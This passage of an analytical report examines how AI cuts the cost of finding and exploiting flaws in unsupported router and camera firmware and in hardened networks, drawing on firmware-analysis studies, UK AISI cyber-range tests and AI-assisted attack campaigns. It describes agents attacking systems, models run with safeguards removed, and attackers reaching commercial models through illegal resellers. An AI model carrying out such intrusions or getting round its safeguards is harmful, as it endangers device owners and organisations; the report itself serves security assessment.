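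The emulation study gives a rough estimate of how many devices updating could have protected. The undisclosed pairs corresponded to about 1.71 million devices online. Of these, 1.04 million, or roughly 60%, were models that remained vulnerable on their newest firmware, so their owners could not have fixed the flaw by updating. The other 670,000 were models whose newest firmware either resisted the exploit or could not be tested. Updating could have protected some of those, so reminding people to update is still worthwhile.

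### Who pays for a fix

A maker earns money from a cheap router once, when it sells it, and every later fix is a cost. Tay and colleagues observe that companies design these products to sell in large numbers at low prices and rarely make security a priority. Part of the cost of a fix is also roughly the same however many people use the device. Somebody has to build and test new firmware for each model, and often for each hardware version, whether the model has 180,000 devices online, like D-Link's DCS-932L camera, or 187, like its DIR-825 router. This suggests that makers would be least willing to pay for fixes to the many models with few devices online.

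Long service lives make support more expensive. If routers stay in use for six to ten years and a brand releases new models every year, the brand accumulates models in people's homes, most of which no longer bring in revenue. Unless a law on support periods prevents it, a maker can set an end date for support and recommend a newer product. When Badola and colleagues told five brands about the kernel flaws, three answered, saying that retired products might get no more updates and that they were looking into the other cases.

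Known flaws stay open only partly for technical reasons. OpenWrt, a volunteer project, publishes replacement firmware for many routers, and Badola and colleagues matched 100 of their 306 devices to one of its releases. For 74 of them, the release used a recent kernel. OpenWrt had recently dropped support for the other 26. A good deal of this hardware can therefore run newer software when someone does the work. Volunteers can't do it for many of the remaining devices because the chip makers keep their drivers secret.

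Customers give makers little reason to fix these flaws. A shopper can compare prices and Wi-Fi speeds, but can't see how old a router's kernel is or whether anyone will still be patching it in five years. Few people seem to ask, either. Badola and colleagues collected 22,875 Reddit comments about the devices in their sample, then used a language model followed by hand labelling to find those about security. Only 267 concerned the security or privacy of the devices themselves, and 35 of those were about updates. In a small check, the model missed 5 of 11 relevant comments, so the true numbers may be about twice as high. Even then, well under 1% of all the comments would be about updates.

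The owner also has little to gain from acting. A hijacked router usually keeps working, and the attacker may use it to flood somebody else's website with traffic. The attacker may also go on to attack other devices in the owner's house, but much of the harm falls on strangers. In Arizona State University's article on the emulation study, lead researcher Hui Jun Tay recommends replacing a router every four to five years. An owner who follows that advice pays the full price of a new router, though much of the benefit goes to other people.

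## What AI changes in finding flaws in old firmware

Fixing a device model costs its maker roughly the same however many people use it, and attackers used to face a similar problem. To hijack a particular router, an attacker had to get its firmware, work out how it ran, find a flaw and write an exploit. That could take a skilled person weeks or months, which was worthwhile for a model with 100,000 units online but not for one with 200. Rare devices therefore had some protection, even though their software was no safer. They lose much of that protection if AI can do the same work for far less money.

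### How many units repay the work

Suppose it costs F to study a model well enough to hijack it, and each hijacked unit is worth v to the attacker. Hijacking n units brings in n × v, so the attacker breaks even at

n* = F / v

As a hypothetical example, if F is $20,000 and v is $1, nobody would attack a device model for money unless at least 20,000 units were online. If AI reduces F to $200, 200 units are enough.

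In the 2021 count by Wang and colleagues, four of the seven D-Link models listed earlier had more than 20,000 devices online. If a model needed only 200 devices online to be worth attacking, the DIR-850L and DIR-645 would also qualify, but the DIR-825, with 187, would not. Those two additional models had about 12,600 devices between them, compared with about 478,000 for the four common models. Cheaper analysis can therefore make many more models worth attacking while adding relatively few devices.

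In the formula, n should count only the units that the attacker can reach and that still have the flaw, and v should be the value of each unit minus the cost of attacking it. If an attacker must drive to every house, the trip may cost more than a hijacked router is worth, and then no number of units would make the attack worthwhile.

Shared code lowers the threshold at which rare models become worth attacking. An attacker who discovered the flaw shared by 31 retired D-Link models could have spread the fixed cost, F, over all 31, though adapting the exploit to each would have added some cost. Rarity may never have given a model with 200 units much protection if it shares its web server with a model that has 100,000.

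The value of a unit also varies widely. One home router adds a little traffic to a botnet, but a router in front of a waterworks might be worth $50,000 to some attackers (another invented figure). Such an attacker would have paid the full $20,000 to get into that one device, so rarity never protected such a router from well-funded attackers. With a lower F, people who could not have afforded the work before can also get in.

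AI may also reduce only part of F. If $2,000 of the original $20,000 pays for devices and exploit testing, and AI makes everything else free, the break-even number is 2,000 devices. The DIR-645, with 1,434 devices, is then no longer worth attacking. So the effect on rare models depends heavily on which parts of the work AI can do.

### Old devices that were already cheap to attack

For many old devices, F was close to zero before AI. An attacker who gets in with a factory password doesn't need to study the firmware, and most users in the Broadband Genie survey had never changed their factory password.

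Exploiting known flaws takes nearly as little work. Even if each of the 54 exploits in Tay and colleagues' study had taken eight hours to write, the work would average less than an hour and a half for each of the 312 device models on which at least one exploit succeeded. Some of those successes were false alarms, but the work per model would still be small.

This supports the view that AI adds little to the danger from old devices. Cheap analysis would most obviously affect the retired D-Link models with no known flaw, which averaged about 1,900 devices each. With the invented figures above, a typical one of these models has far too few devices to be worth attacking when F is $20,000, but easily enough when F is $200. However, these models together made up only 8% of D-Link's retired devices online.

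The 8% probably understates what AI could add, because some known flaws are of little use to an attacker. Only about one in six of D-Link's retired devices belonged to models with a known flaw that could give an attacker full control even on the newest firmware. For many of the others, an attacker might still gain from finding a better flaw. New discoveries would therefore help with between 8% and about 83% of devices, a range consistent with either a small or a large effect from AI.

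AI could also prolong the search for flaws. People find new flaws in a device less often a few years after its maker ends support, possibly because researchers move on to newer products. If examining an old device takes very little effort, somebody may examine it again ten years after it went off sale.

### The Broadcom flaw that took less than a week

The clearest real example so far is a flaw in Wi-Fi software that Broadcom supplies with its chips, which Kaiser presented at a Paris conference on 16 October 2026 in *One Parser, Two Bugs, Many Routers* (Kaiser, 2026). The flaw dates from at least 2010 and lets an attacker within Wi-Fi range take over a router without knowing the password. The research took less than a week with leading AI models, and Kaiser estimated that it would have taken months without AI. Kaiser concluded that complexity no longer keeps software secure.

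Kaiser demonstrated the flaw on equipment from three of Belgium's four main internet providers and estimated how many customers have an affected gateway, the box that connects a home to the internet. Kaiser based the estimates on data from the Belgian telecoms regulator and the providers' announcements.

| Provider | Subscribers | Estimated affected gateways |
|---|---:|---:|
| Proximus | 2,318,000 | 850,000 |
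| VOO (older equipment) | About 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Orange Belgium | About 547,000 | 210,000 |
| Telenet | About 1,758,000 | Unknown |

The total is about 1.56 million gateways, or 46% of the subscribers of Proximus, VOO and Orange Belgium. Kaiser has medium confidence in these figures and called on the providers to publish exact ones. On 15 October, nearly three months after Kaiser first reported the flaw to Broadcom, none of the affected devices had a patch.

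The time saved is one person's estimate, and nobody ran the same project without AI for comparison. Kaiser was also a specialist who could have done the research without AI. The case is good evidence that AI makes an expert much faster, but we can't infer from it how a beginner would have done.

Broadcom told Kaiser that it had known about the flaw since 2018 and that other outsiders had reported it too, so people had already found it, probably without much help from AI. AI made it easier for one more person to find it. That still matters for a device whose known flaws stay unpatched, because each rediscovery makes it more likely that someone will exploit the flaw.

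Reports differ on how far Broadcom's fix got. Amir (2026), in *A 16-year-old bug could be putting millions of routers at risk*, reported that Broadcom says it fixed the flaw in 2018, but that the fix never reached the routers. Kaiser called the 2018 patch incomplete and said that Broadcom then advised manufacturers to switch to different software. Lazzaroni (2026), in *Un pirate peut prendre le contrôle de votre Livebox ou box SFR*, reported that Kaiser surveyed Wi-Fi networks in Paris by listening to their signals. Orange's Livebox 5 and SFR's Box Plus appeared unpatched, while Orange's newer Livebox 6 and a Bouygues Telecom box appeared fixed, so some manufacturers evidently acted on the flaw. Kaiser considers it a definite forever-day for devices with one older family of Broadcom chips.

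The 1.56 million Belgian gateways belong to only about seven models. Under the break-even rule, even with an F of $20,000, an attacker who could hijack them all would break even if each was worth slightly more than one cent. These gateways were always too common for the cost of research to protect them.

The gateways are also protected by distance, because an attacker has to be within radio range of each one. Nobody can take over all of them from another country, and reaching a typical home probably costs more than its router is worth to a botnet. Lazzaroni considers the flaw more dangerous in targeted attacks, for instance by someone parked outside a company or a hotel, and as of 19 October had found no public sign that criminals were using it. The case is therefore much stronger evidence about the cost of finding old flaws than about mass hijacking.

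### What AI systems have found in firmware

Several research teams have tested AI on firmware more systematically. Most used agents, meaning language models that can run software tools and choose their next step based on the results.

*LLMs as Firmware Experts* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents FirmHive, a system in which agents divide a firmware image among themselves and delegate parts of the work to further agents. The researchers ran it on 49 images from Netgear, D-Link, TP-Link and Tenda, which other researchers had already used to test conventional tools. FirmHive produced 1,802 alerts about possible flaws, while two of the best conventional tools produced 1,109 and 644.

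The researchers checked 200 of the alerts by hand and judged 142 (71%) to be real flaws. They also checked 100 possible flaws that FirmHive had dismissed and found that 26 were real. If the 71% holds for all the alerts, FirmHive found nearly 1,300 real flaws, or about 26 per image. By the paper's figures, just under half the alerts from the better conventional tool were correct, so FirmHive found more than twice as many real flaws as that tool.

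These numbers may overstate how easy the products are to break into. Zhang and colleagues counted a flaw as real if an attacker who was connected to the device and had a valid login could exploit it, so many of the flaws may be useless to a stranger on the internet. An attacker would also still have to write a working exploit for any flaw on the list.

For each image, FirmHive took an average of 2.3 hours and processed 17.43 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. At a made-up price of $1 per million tokens, that would cost about $17. The invented F of $200 is therefore not absurdly low for the reading part of the job. But the $17 pays only for a list of possible flaws, and somebody has to sort through it because nearly three in ten entries are wrong.

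How the agents worked together mattered more than which model they used. A single agent with the same tools raised about one alert per image, while FirmHive raised 37. When Zhang and colleagues tried four language models on ten of the images, between 68.5% and 73% of the alerts were correct. All four models are now old, so a similar system would probably do better today.

These results call for caution because the firmware was old and well studied. Researchers had been publishing flaws in these images for years, and the language models' training data may include some of those reports. Flaws could be harder to find in firmware that nobody has written about. Much of the long tail of devices runs such firmware, and cheap analysis would matter most there.

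Smaller models can also find flaws if they have suitable training data. Rumman, Islam and Rahman (2026), in *Cross-Corpus Evaluation of Generalizable Vulnerability Detection in IoT Firmware*, collected firmware source code from the code-sharing site GitHub and had three experts check which samples contained flaws. They then trained several models to tell flawed code from harmless code. Models trained on firmware did better than models trained on general software. The best combination of models missed 21% of the flaws when set to raise false alarms on only 0.5% of harmless samples. A conventional code checker missed 71%.

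Because flaws are rare, even a false-alarm rate of 0.5% can produce more false alarms than real finds. In a program with 10,000 pieces of code, ten of them flawed, a detector this good would find about eight of the ten and raise about 50 false alarms. Someone checking only the flagged pieces would still have far less code to read. The bigger limitation is that Rumman and colleagues tested source code, while an attacker who downloads a router's firmware normally gets compiled machine code.

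In *VEXAIoT*, Swinea, Aryal and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can carry out attacks on embedded devices. They had agents attempt ten kinds of attack, 20 times each, on a system called IoTGoat. The agents succeeded in 189 of these 200 runs and in 58 of 60 runs on a second system, Metasploitable2, for an overall rate of 95%. Most kinds of attack took less than a minute. Of the 11 failures on IoTGoat, five happened because the language model refused to help and five because it wrote faulty commands.

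The 95% figure means little for devices in use. IoTGoat and Metasploitable2 are training systems that their makers filled with flaws for students to practise on. Both ran as virtual machines on a computer, and the agents started with access to the target's network. One output that Swinea and colleagues printed describes the target as an IoTGoat challenge, so the model may have been drawing on published solutions. The agents also relied partly on a public collection of exploits. The experiment is better evidence that AI can automate attacks that were already easy than that it can break into devices that used to take too much work to study.

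### Where agents still need people and hardware

In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) at Arizona State University tested AI agents on firmware from real products. They found flaws in what they describe as small firmware for embedded systems. They are withholding the product names while the makers work on the flaws, and they don't say how many flaws they found, so nobody can calculate a success rate. They searched partly for flaws that the firmware might have inherited from open-source software. They used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which they consider less specialised in security than Mythos or Fable 5, so their results probably understate what the best models can do.

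In their account, the agents still needed people for some of the work. To check a suspected flaw in a device's Bluetooth connection, an agent asked the researchers to buy equipment that records Bluetooth traffic, and recommended particular brands and models. People then had to handle the equipment for the agent, so a fully automated search would have stopped at this point.

Testing on a real device also prevented a mistake. One agent reported a weakness in the encryption of a Bluetooth connection. The code looked wrong, but the recorded traffic showed that the device wasn't encrypting the connection and never ran that code. The agent withdrew the report only because the researchers had insisted on a test. When they asked for flaws without requiring checks, the agents made guesses that were hard to confirm and often wrong.

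Such tests require a device, and sometimes the firmware is also hard to get. Makers publish images for many products, but when an internet provider manages and updates the gateways itself, the public may have no copy to download. Telenet has more than 1.7 million subscribers, but Kaiser could not obtain one of its gateways and so could not say whether they had the Broadcom flaw. A researcher might have to wait months for a second-hand camera if the brand no longer exists and only 200 units are left online.

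Closed software slows the work further. The agents in Bajaj and colleagues' study were less effective without tools that make machine code easier to read. In Expert Insights' *Wireless DoS Flaw In Broadcom Chipsets Disrupts ASUS Routers*, Ben Ronallo of the security company Black Duck discussed a different Broadcom flaw, which knocks devices off Wi-Fi. He said that testing effectively for such flaws takes a compatible access point and antenna, and that closed firmware "makes introspection much more difficult". Kaiser's week of work shows that an expert with AI can overcome these difficulties, at least on common chips.

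Unusual processors and file formats are probably a bigger obstacle for rare devices. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their 49 firmware images may under-represent both. Most of Tay and colleagues' images would not run in the emulator, even though they came from well-known brands. Researchers therefore have the least evidence about the devices whose unusual designs protected them best. Success rates would probably be lower on an obscure industrial controller than on popular routers.

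Emulation could remove some of the need for physical devices. Bajaj and colleagues say that making firmware run without its original hardware takes substantial work, and that physical testing is slow because devices are in short supply. They see emulation as a promising next job for agents. If agents become good at it, they could make a rare model easier to test as well as making its code easier to read.

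Criminals may already need less testing than researchers do. A researcher who reports a flaw that doesn't exist wastes the maker's time and loses credibility, so buying the device to check makes sense. A criminal can try an unconfirmed exploit on strangers' devices and accept that most attempts will fail or crash something. The costs that held up these research teams may therefore protect rare devices less than the teams' experience suggests.

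## What AI can do against well-defended systems

The effort needed to study a product has given some rare old devices a little protection and well-defended software far more, but AI can now do much of that work. In November 2026 a model repeatedly took over a simulated company network that had strong defences and no planted weakness, at a median cost of $168.

### Flaws in operating systems and browsers

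Anthropic published its technical findings on Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, after about a month of testing, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days*. Anthropic reported that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. Many of the flaws were ten or twenty years old, and one had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security, for 27 years. When it launched Project Glasswing, which lets selected companies and open-source developers use the model to fix their own software, Anthropic said the model had found thousands of zero-days, many of them critical.

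Few of them had fixes at that point, and Anthropic gave technical details only for some that developers had already patched. In May it opened a public dashboard of the flaws it had reported to open-source projects. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, relayed that on 22 May it listed 1,596 flaws in 281 projects, and 97 of those flaws (6%) had a known patch. By 2 November, Anthropic's (2026) dashboard listed 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, with 629 (12%) patched.

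The May figure was bound to be low because many of the reports were only a few weeks old, and Anthropic follows the industry custom of giving developers 90 days before it publishes a flaw. The November figure is harder to excuse, because even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of those 1,596 flaws still had no known patch more than five months later. Developers may have fixed some of them without telling anyone, and Anthropic may have withdrawn others.

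The security company VulnCheck calculated a much lower share. Five months into the project, it counted 202 fixes, or 0.8% of everything the model had found. But only 9.8% of the findings had reached a developer, because people have to check each one before Anthropic reports it. VulnCheck counted roughly 2,300 flaws as either fixed or reported and awaiting a fix. About 9% of those had been fixed, which is consistent with the dashboard.

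These figures suggest that flaws can go unfixed in supported software as well as in old devices. Support makes a fix possible, but somebody still has to check the report, write the patch and release it. The figures don't show how quickly the best-defended products get fixes, though, because the 680 projects probably include many small volunteer ones and the dashboard leaves out commercial software.

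In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier denies that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models. If he is right, the danger to well-defended software is greater, since more people would have access to a model that can find such flaws. He also objects that Anthropic asks people to trust its data without releasing the details, which is a good reason not to rely too heavily on Anthropic's totals.

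CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), gave models 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The most capable models turned an average of 20 of these into exploits that could run an attacker's code. Writing a working exploit for a modern browser used to take a specialist. However, the models didn't have to find the flaws, and an attacker who controls this part of Chrome still has to get past the barriers that separate it from the rest of the computer.

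### From a weak network to a strong one

Finding a flaw is only one part of breaking into an organisation. AISI uses cyber ranges to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack, from a first connection to control of something valuable.

The Last Ones, a test range from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), simulates an attack on a small company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The network is weakly defended, and its builders put in a route for the attacker to find. Before April 2026, no publicly released model had completed the attack. Mythos Preview then did so in 3 of 10 attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attacks, so a second company soon had a model with this ability.

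Models also kept getting further on The Last Ones as AISI let them use more tokens, up to the highest limit it tried, 100 million.

A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system, so it is the closest of the three to the embedded devices in factories and waterworks. A later version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. That version also doubled its predecessor's score on The Last Ones.

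AISI then built Zero Energy, a range without a planted route. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) presents it as AISI's hardest range so far. The range simulates the network of a firm that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

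The network described in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) follows many good defensive practices, including separate account systems for the corporate, management and research sections, a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software on the machines that looks for attacks. A model began with a connection to the network but no login. Its only instruction was to gain administrator control of the research section.

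| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---:|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

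A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of a fault in the test infrastructure. OpenAI released all three models tested on Zero Energy between July and November 2026, so models went from never succeeding to always succeeding within a few months. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A human expert needs 20 hours for The Last Ones, a much easier network, which would cost $2,000 at a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour.

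Under the break-even rule for old devices, an attacker spreads the cost of research over many identical units. A company network is usually one of a kind, so a single break-in has to cover the full cost of the work. If that work costs a few hundred dollars, many more companies become worth attacking.

According to AISI, the models succeeded by forming hypotheses about the defences, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges, where a model could make a lot of progress by recognising a planted weakness. The agents that attacked the training system IoTGoat may have drawn on published solutions, but that is much less plausible for these models because their target network was newly built and had no intended solution.

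### What Zero Energy leaves open

Twelve successes in twelve runs is a strong result, but every run was against the same network, so the result can't show how often the model would succeed against a different one with equally good defences. Even on this network, the true success rate could be well below 100%, since a model that succeeds 78% of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of succeeding in all twelve runs.

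AISI also misconfigured the range's router, which let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The test is therefore better evidence of what a model can do once inside than of whether it can get through a well-maintained outer defence. Real attackers sometimes get such access through an old or badly configured edge device, so the mistake was not unrealistic.

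Protective software ran automatically during the attacks, but no security team was there to notice 15 hours of unusual activity and cut the intruder off. The results don't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do damage in a live network.

Some of the defences were missing or out of date. AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections, including one that guards stored login details, because they did not work well in the simulation. The patches on the machines dated from before September 2026, while AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. A network more than two months behind on patches doesn't fully meet the definition of a hardened target, even if it is much better maintained than most.

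Zero Energy was also small, with no cloud services and no real users. Zorz notes that it had no "legacy clutter" either. The small size probably made the attack easier because there was less to search, but the lack of users and old equipment probably made it harder. In a real company, an attacker can trick an employee or look for a forgotten server.

AISI regards its findings as a lower bound on what the models can do, since better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results. However, it had disabled the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work, so an ordinary OpenAI customer would not get the same performance.

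Results on real products were more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a set of challenges in which models look for zero-days in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The labels are only a loose guide to what a model finds difficult, as GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Neither model solved any challenges at the highest level, Elite, even though GPT-6 Astra won every completed run on Zero Energy.

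OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if the model can, without human help, either build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Zero Energy is fairly direct evidence for the second ability. AISI said its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold. The Elite failures suggest that GPT-6 Astra, at least, did not clearly have the first ability.

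The NCSC responded on the day AISI published its results, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the NCSC's warning that the results are not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". But the NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet the government's security standards. It expected such attacks to be detectable, which helps only organisations that are watching for them and can react in time.

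That reading fits the evidence well. The NCSC was most worried about organisations with mediocre defences, somewhere between a neglected router and a hardened network. These organisations far outnumber hardened networks, and they should usually be easier targets for a model that can defeat Zero Energy.

### How soon open models catch up

OpenAI can refuse service to a customer who uses its models for crime, but anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. AISI's tests without safeguards therefore better indicate what attackers could do with an equally capable open model than what they can do with OpenAI's public service.

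The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. CAISI and AISI found that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, about 100 days after Anthropic announced the first model to complete it. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, but on average it reached only step 17 of 32, while the best US models reached step 28.5. The best earlier open model, GLM-5.2, had reached step 11. The gap was wider on the Chrome flaws, where Kimi K3 produced no exploit that could run an attacker's code and the best models averaged 20 out of 41. Open models may therefore catch up on attacking weak networks sooner than on exploiting hardened software.

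Estimates of how far open models trail frontier models overall have shortened. AISI estimated that open models were six to ten months behind on hacking tasks in 2025. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported a later AISI estimate of four to seven months, and KBY Technologies gave four to six months in December 2026. If an open model matches GPT-6.2 Astra's ability four to six months after AISI's November tests, it would do so between March and May 2027. The NCSC forecasts more loosely that open models will probably reach comparable ability during 2027.

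The more exact dates are less certain. AISI cautioned that its earlier comparison could not predict whether open models would repeat the big jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and the two Astra models have made another big jump since then. The delay may be longer on the hardest tasks than on the ordinary tasks used to measure it. Even if it were twice as long as measured, open models would have the ability by November 2027, well within the service life of nearly every router now in use.

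### How fixing maintained software exposes old devices

Well-defended systems and neglected devices share a lot of code. Home routers typically run a version of Linux, and so do many of the world's best-maintained servers, so a flaw in the Linux kernel may be present in both.

Linux maintainers fix the flaw and publish the corrected source code, and owners of supported servers install the update. On an old router with the same code, the flaw is now publicly known (an n-day) and will never be patched (a forever-day).

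Publishing a fix can help attackers as well as owners. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) points out that a patch gives attackers "a roadmap to the bug", and that a large share of real harm comes from flaws that are already public.

Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand flaws in October 2026. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, cited this as evidence that AI helps people find and fix flaws faster than ever. This is good news for anyone whose devices receive the patches.

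Most of those thousand flaws probably don't affect a given router. In the source code of D-Link's products, Badola and colleagues found only about 1% of the kernel flaws expected from the version numbers. If the same share held for the new flaws, a month like October would add about ten to the products of a brand like D-Link. The real number could well be lower, since some of the new flaws must be in code newer than the router's kernel. It could also be higher, because the source-code search misses some flaws.

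The age of a flaw therefore matters a great deal, because a router with a kernel from 2011 may well contain a mistake from 2006 but can't contain one from 2020. Many of the flaws that Mythos Preview found were ten or twenty years old. Such flaws have had the most time to spread into products that nobody updates, so AI systems that find them in maintained software are in effect searching part of the old firmware too.

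Other shared programs can spread flaws in the same way. Connected devices contain much open-source software besides Linux, such as the old copies of cURL in smart-home products. Of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported by November, 4,458 had no known patch. As developers fix them, the fixes will become public. Nobody has published a count of how many of these flaws are also in router or camera firmware, so the size of the effect is unknown.

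One more flaw adds little danger to a device that is already easy to take over. An attacker must also be able to reach the flawed code, and many kernel flaws are useful only to someone who is already running a program on the device.

This link makes it harder to say which kind of target AI threatens more. Suppose a company uses AI to find 100 flaws in its supported products and fixes them all. Customers with current products are safer, but customers whose retired products contain the same code are worse off than if nobody had looked. Leaving the flaws alone would not be a good alternative, because attackers can search the same code with similar models.

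### Cryptography that old devices cannot replace

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves who sent it, raises a similar problem. An algorithm can turn out to be weaker than its designers believed, and the usual remedy is to replace it.

The technology industry has begun switching to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. A browser maker can switch with an update, but an unsupported camera will keep the algorithms in its firmware for as long as it is used. The US published its first main post-quantum standards in 2024, so a device that lost support before then almost certainly lacks them.

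If somebody broke one of the camera's algorithms, the harm would depend on what the camera used it for. If the algorithm protected remote logins, an attacker might be able to read a password in transit. If it verified that new firmware came from the maker, an attacker might be able to pass off a fake update as genuine.

Breaking a cryptographic algorithm would do little to help an attacker against the worst-maintained devices, such as a camera that sends its data unencrypted or still has its factory password. It would do more damage to better-built equipment with a long service life, such as an industrial controller that relies on sound encryption and can't be updated.

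## What attackers using AI have broken into so far

Real attackers choose their own targets, unlike in tests such as Zero Energy, where the testers choose the network. So far, the attackers known to use AI have mostly broken into organisations through weak passwords, exposed login pages and familiar kinds of flaw. There is little sign that they have looked specifically for old equipment.

### Six hundred firewalls and no exploit

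AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) gives the most detailed account of a hacking campaign that used AI. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, the attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries.

The attacker got into the firewalls by trying common passwords until some worked. The owners had left the management pages, where an administrator changes the settings, open to the internet with only weak passwords. Amazon did not see the attacker exploit any flaw in the firewalls.

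Each firewall's settings contained details of the network behind it and passwords for remote access, which the attacker used to get further into the network. In several organisations the attacker copied the complete database of login details. The attacker also targeted backup servers. Criminals often do this before locking a company's files for ransom, because a victim with working backups has less reason to pay. Amazon did not report any ransom demands.

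Amazon believes the attacker was a Russian-speaking individual or small group with low to medium technical skill, probably looking for money. At least two commercial AI services helped the attacker write software, plan attacks and decide what to try next inside a victim's network. The attacker had so many different programs that Amazon would normally have attributed them to a well-funded development team. Amazon learned how the attacker used AI because the attacker left attack plans, victims' data and source code on a server that anyone could access.

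Those files also contain notes on repeated failures. The attacker tried publicly known flaws, some of them several years old, but often found that the owner had patched the service, blocked access to it, or was running a version without the flaw. When a ready-made exploit failed, the attacker couldn't repair it or write a new one, and moved on to an easier target. In one case, the notes describe the victim's most important systems as "well-protected".

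AI probably added little to the first step, since botnets were trying common passwords on routers and cameras long before language models could write useful code. Dealing with hundreds of different company networks at once is harder, and AI seems to have let one person start many more break-ins without making that person much better at finishing them. Amazon thinks a campaign this size would previously have needed a larger and more skilled team, though this is an informed estimate because nobody can observe how the same attacker would have done without AI.

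The campaign is good evidence that AI helps attackers against poorly secured targets, but much weaker evidence about old devices. Amazon doesn't give the firewalls' ages or firmware versions, so some may have been past end of life. Strong passwords and two-factor authentication would probably have stopped the attacker, but replacing old firewalls would not have, because a new, fully patched one with the same settings would have been just as easy to enter.

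The failures are more relevant to legacy devices, because patches stopped this attacker several times and legacy devices don't get patches. But an attacker who can only use ready-made exploits needs someone else to have published one, which is more likely for a popular router than a rare one.

The campaign took place before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, so the attacker's failures are a poor guide to what someone could do with the best models of December. The campaign also isn't evidence that AI played any part in FortiBleed, the thefts of login details that followed in June.

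### The rise since September

Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that, as of 22 September 2026, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

Two months later, in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026), published on 24 November, three officials at the British agency described "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Attackers had started using agent software designed for authorised security testing, which can try all of an organisation's internet-facing systems in quick succession. The attacks caused problems ranging from outages to full break-ins, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026).

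The officials stressed that none of the weaknesses was new and that a typical attacker could already get the tools the agents used. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agents differed in their speed, persistence and low cost. Attackers could run the software on cheap open models, or on commercial models through illegal resellers. An agent could now find within minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

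The NCSC thought good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. This fits the view that AI mainly speeds up attacks on organisations that neglect basic security, although part of the NCSC's job is to persuade organisations not to neglect it. Neither Johnson nor Martin says how many incidents there were, so it's hard to tell how large the rise was.

Some of these familiar weaknesses may have been in legacy devices. Johnson reports that the NCSC and other experts blame decades of postponed maintenance, which has left organisations with outdated equipment that nobody monitors. But Johnson also notes that owners could still patch most of the weaknesses, so most were not forever-days. In those cases the owners, rather than the makers, had failed to act.

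The security company CrowdStrike described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker picked the target and left an AI agent to find a way in. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a flaw in a web application. Programmers have known about this type of flaw for decades, but perhaps nobody had noticed this particular one before. Finding even a familiar type of flaw can require a search that used to take up a skilled person's time.

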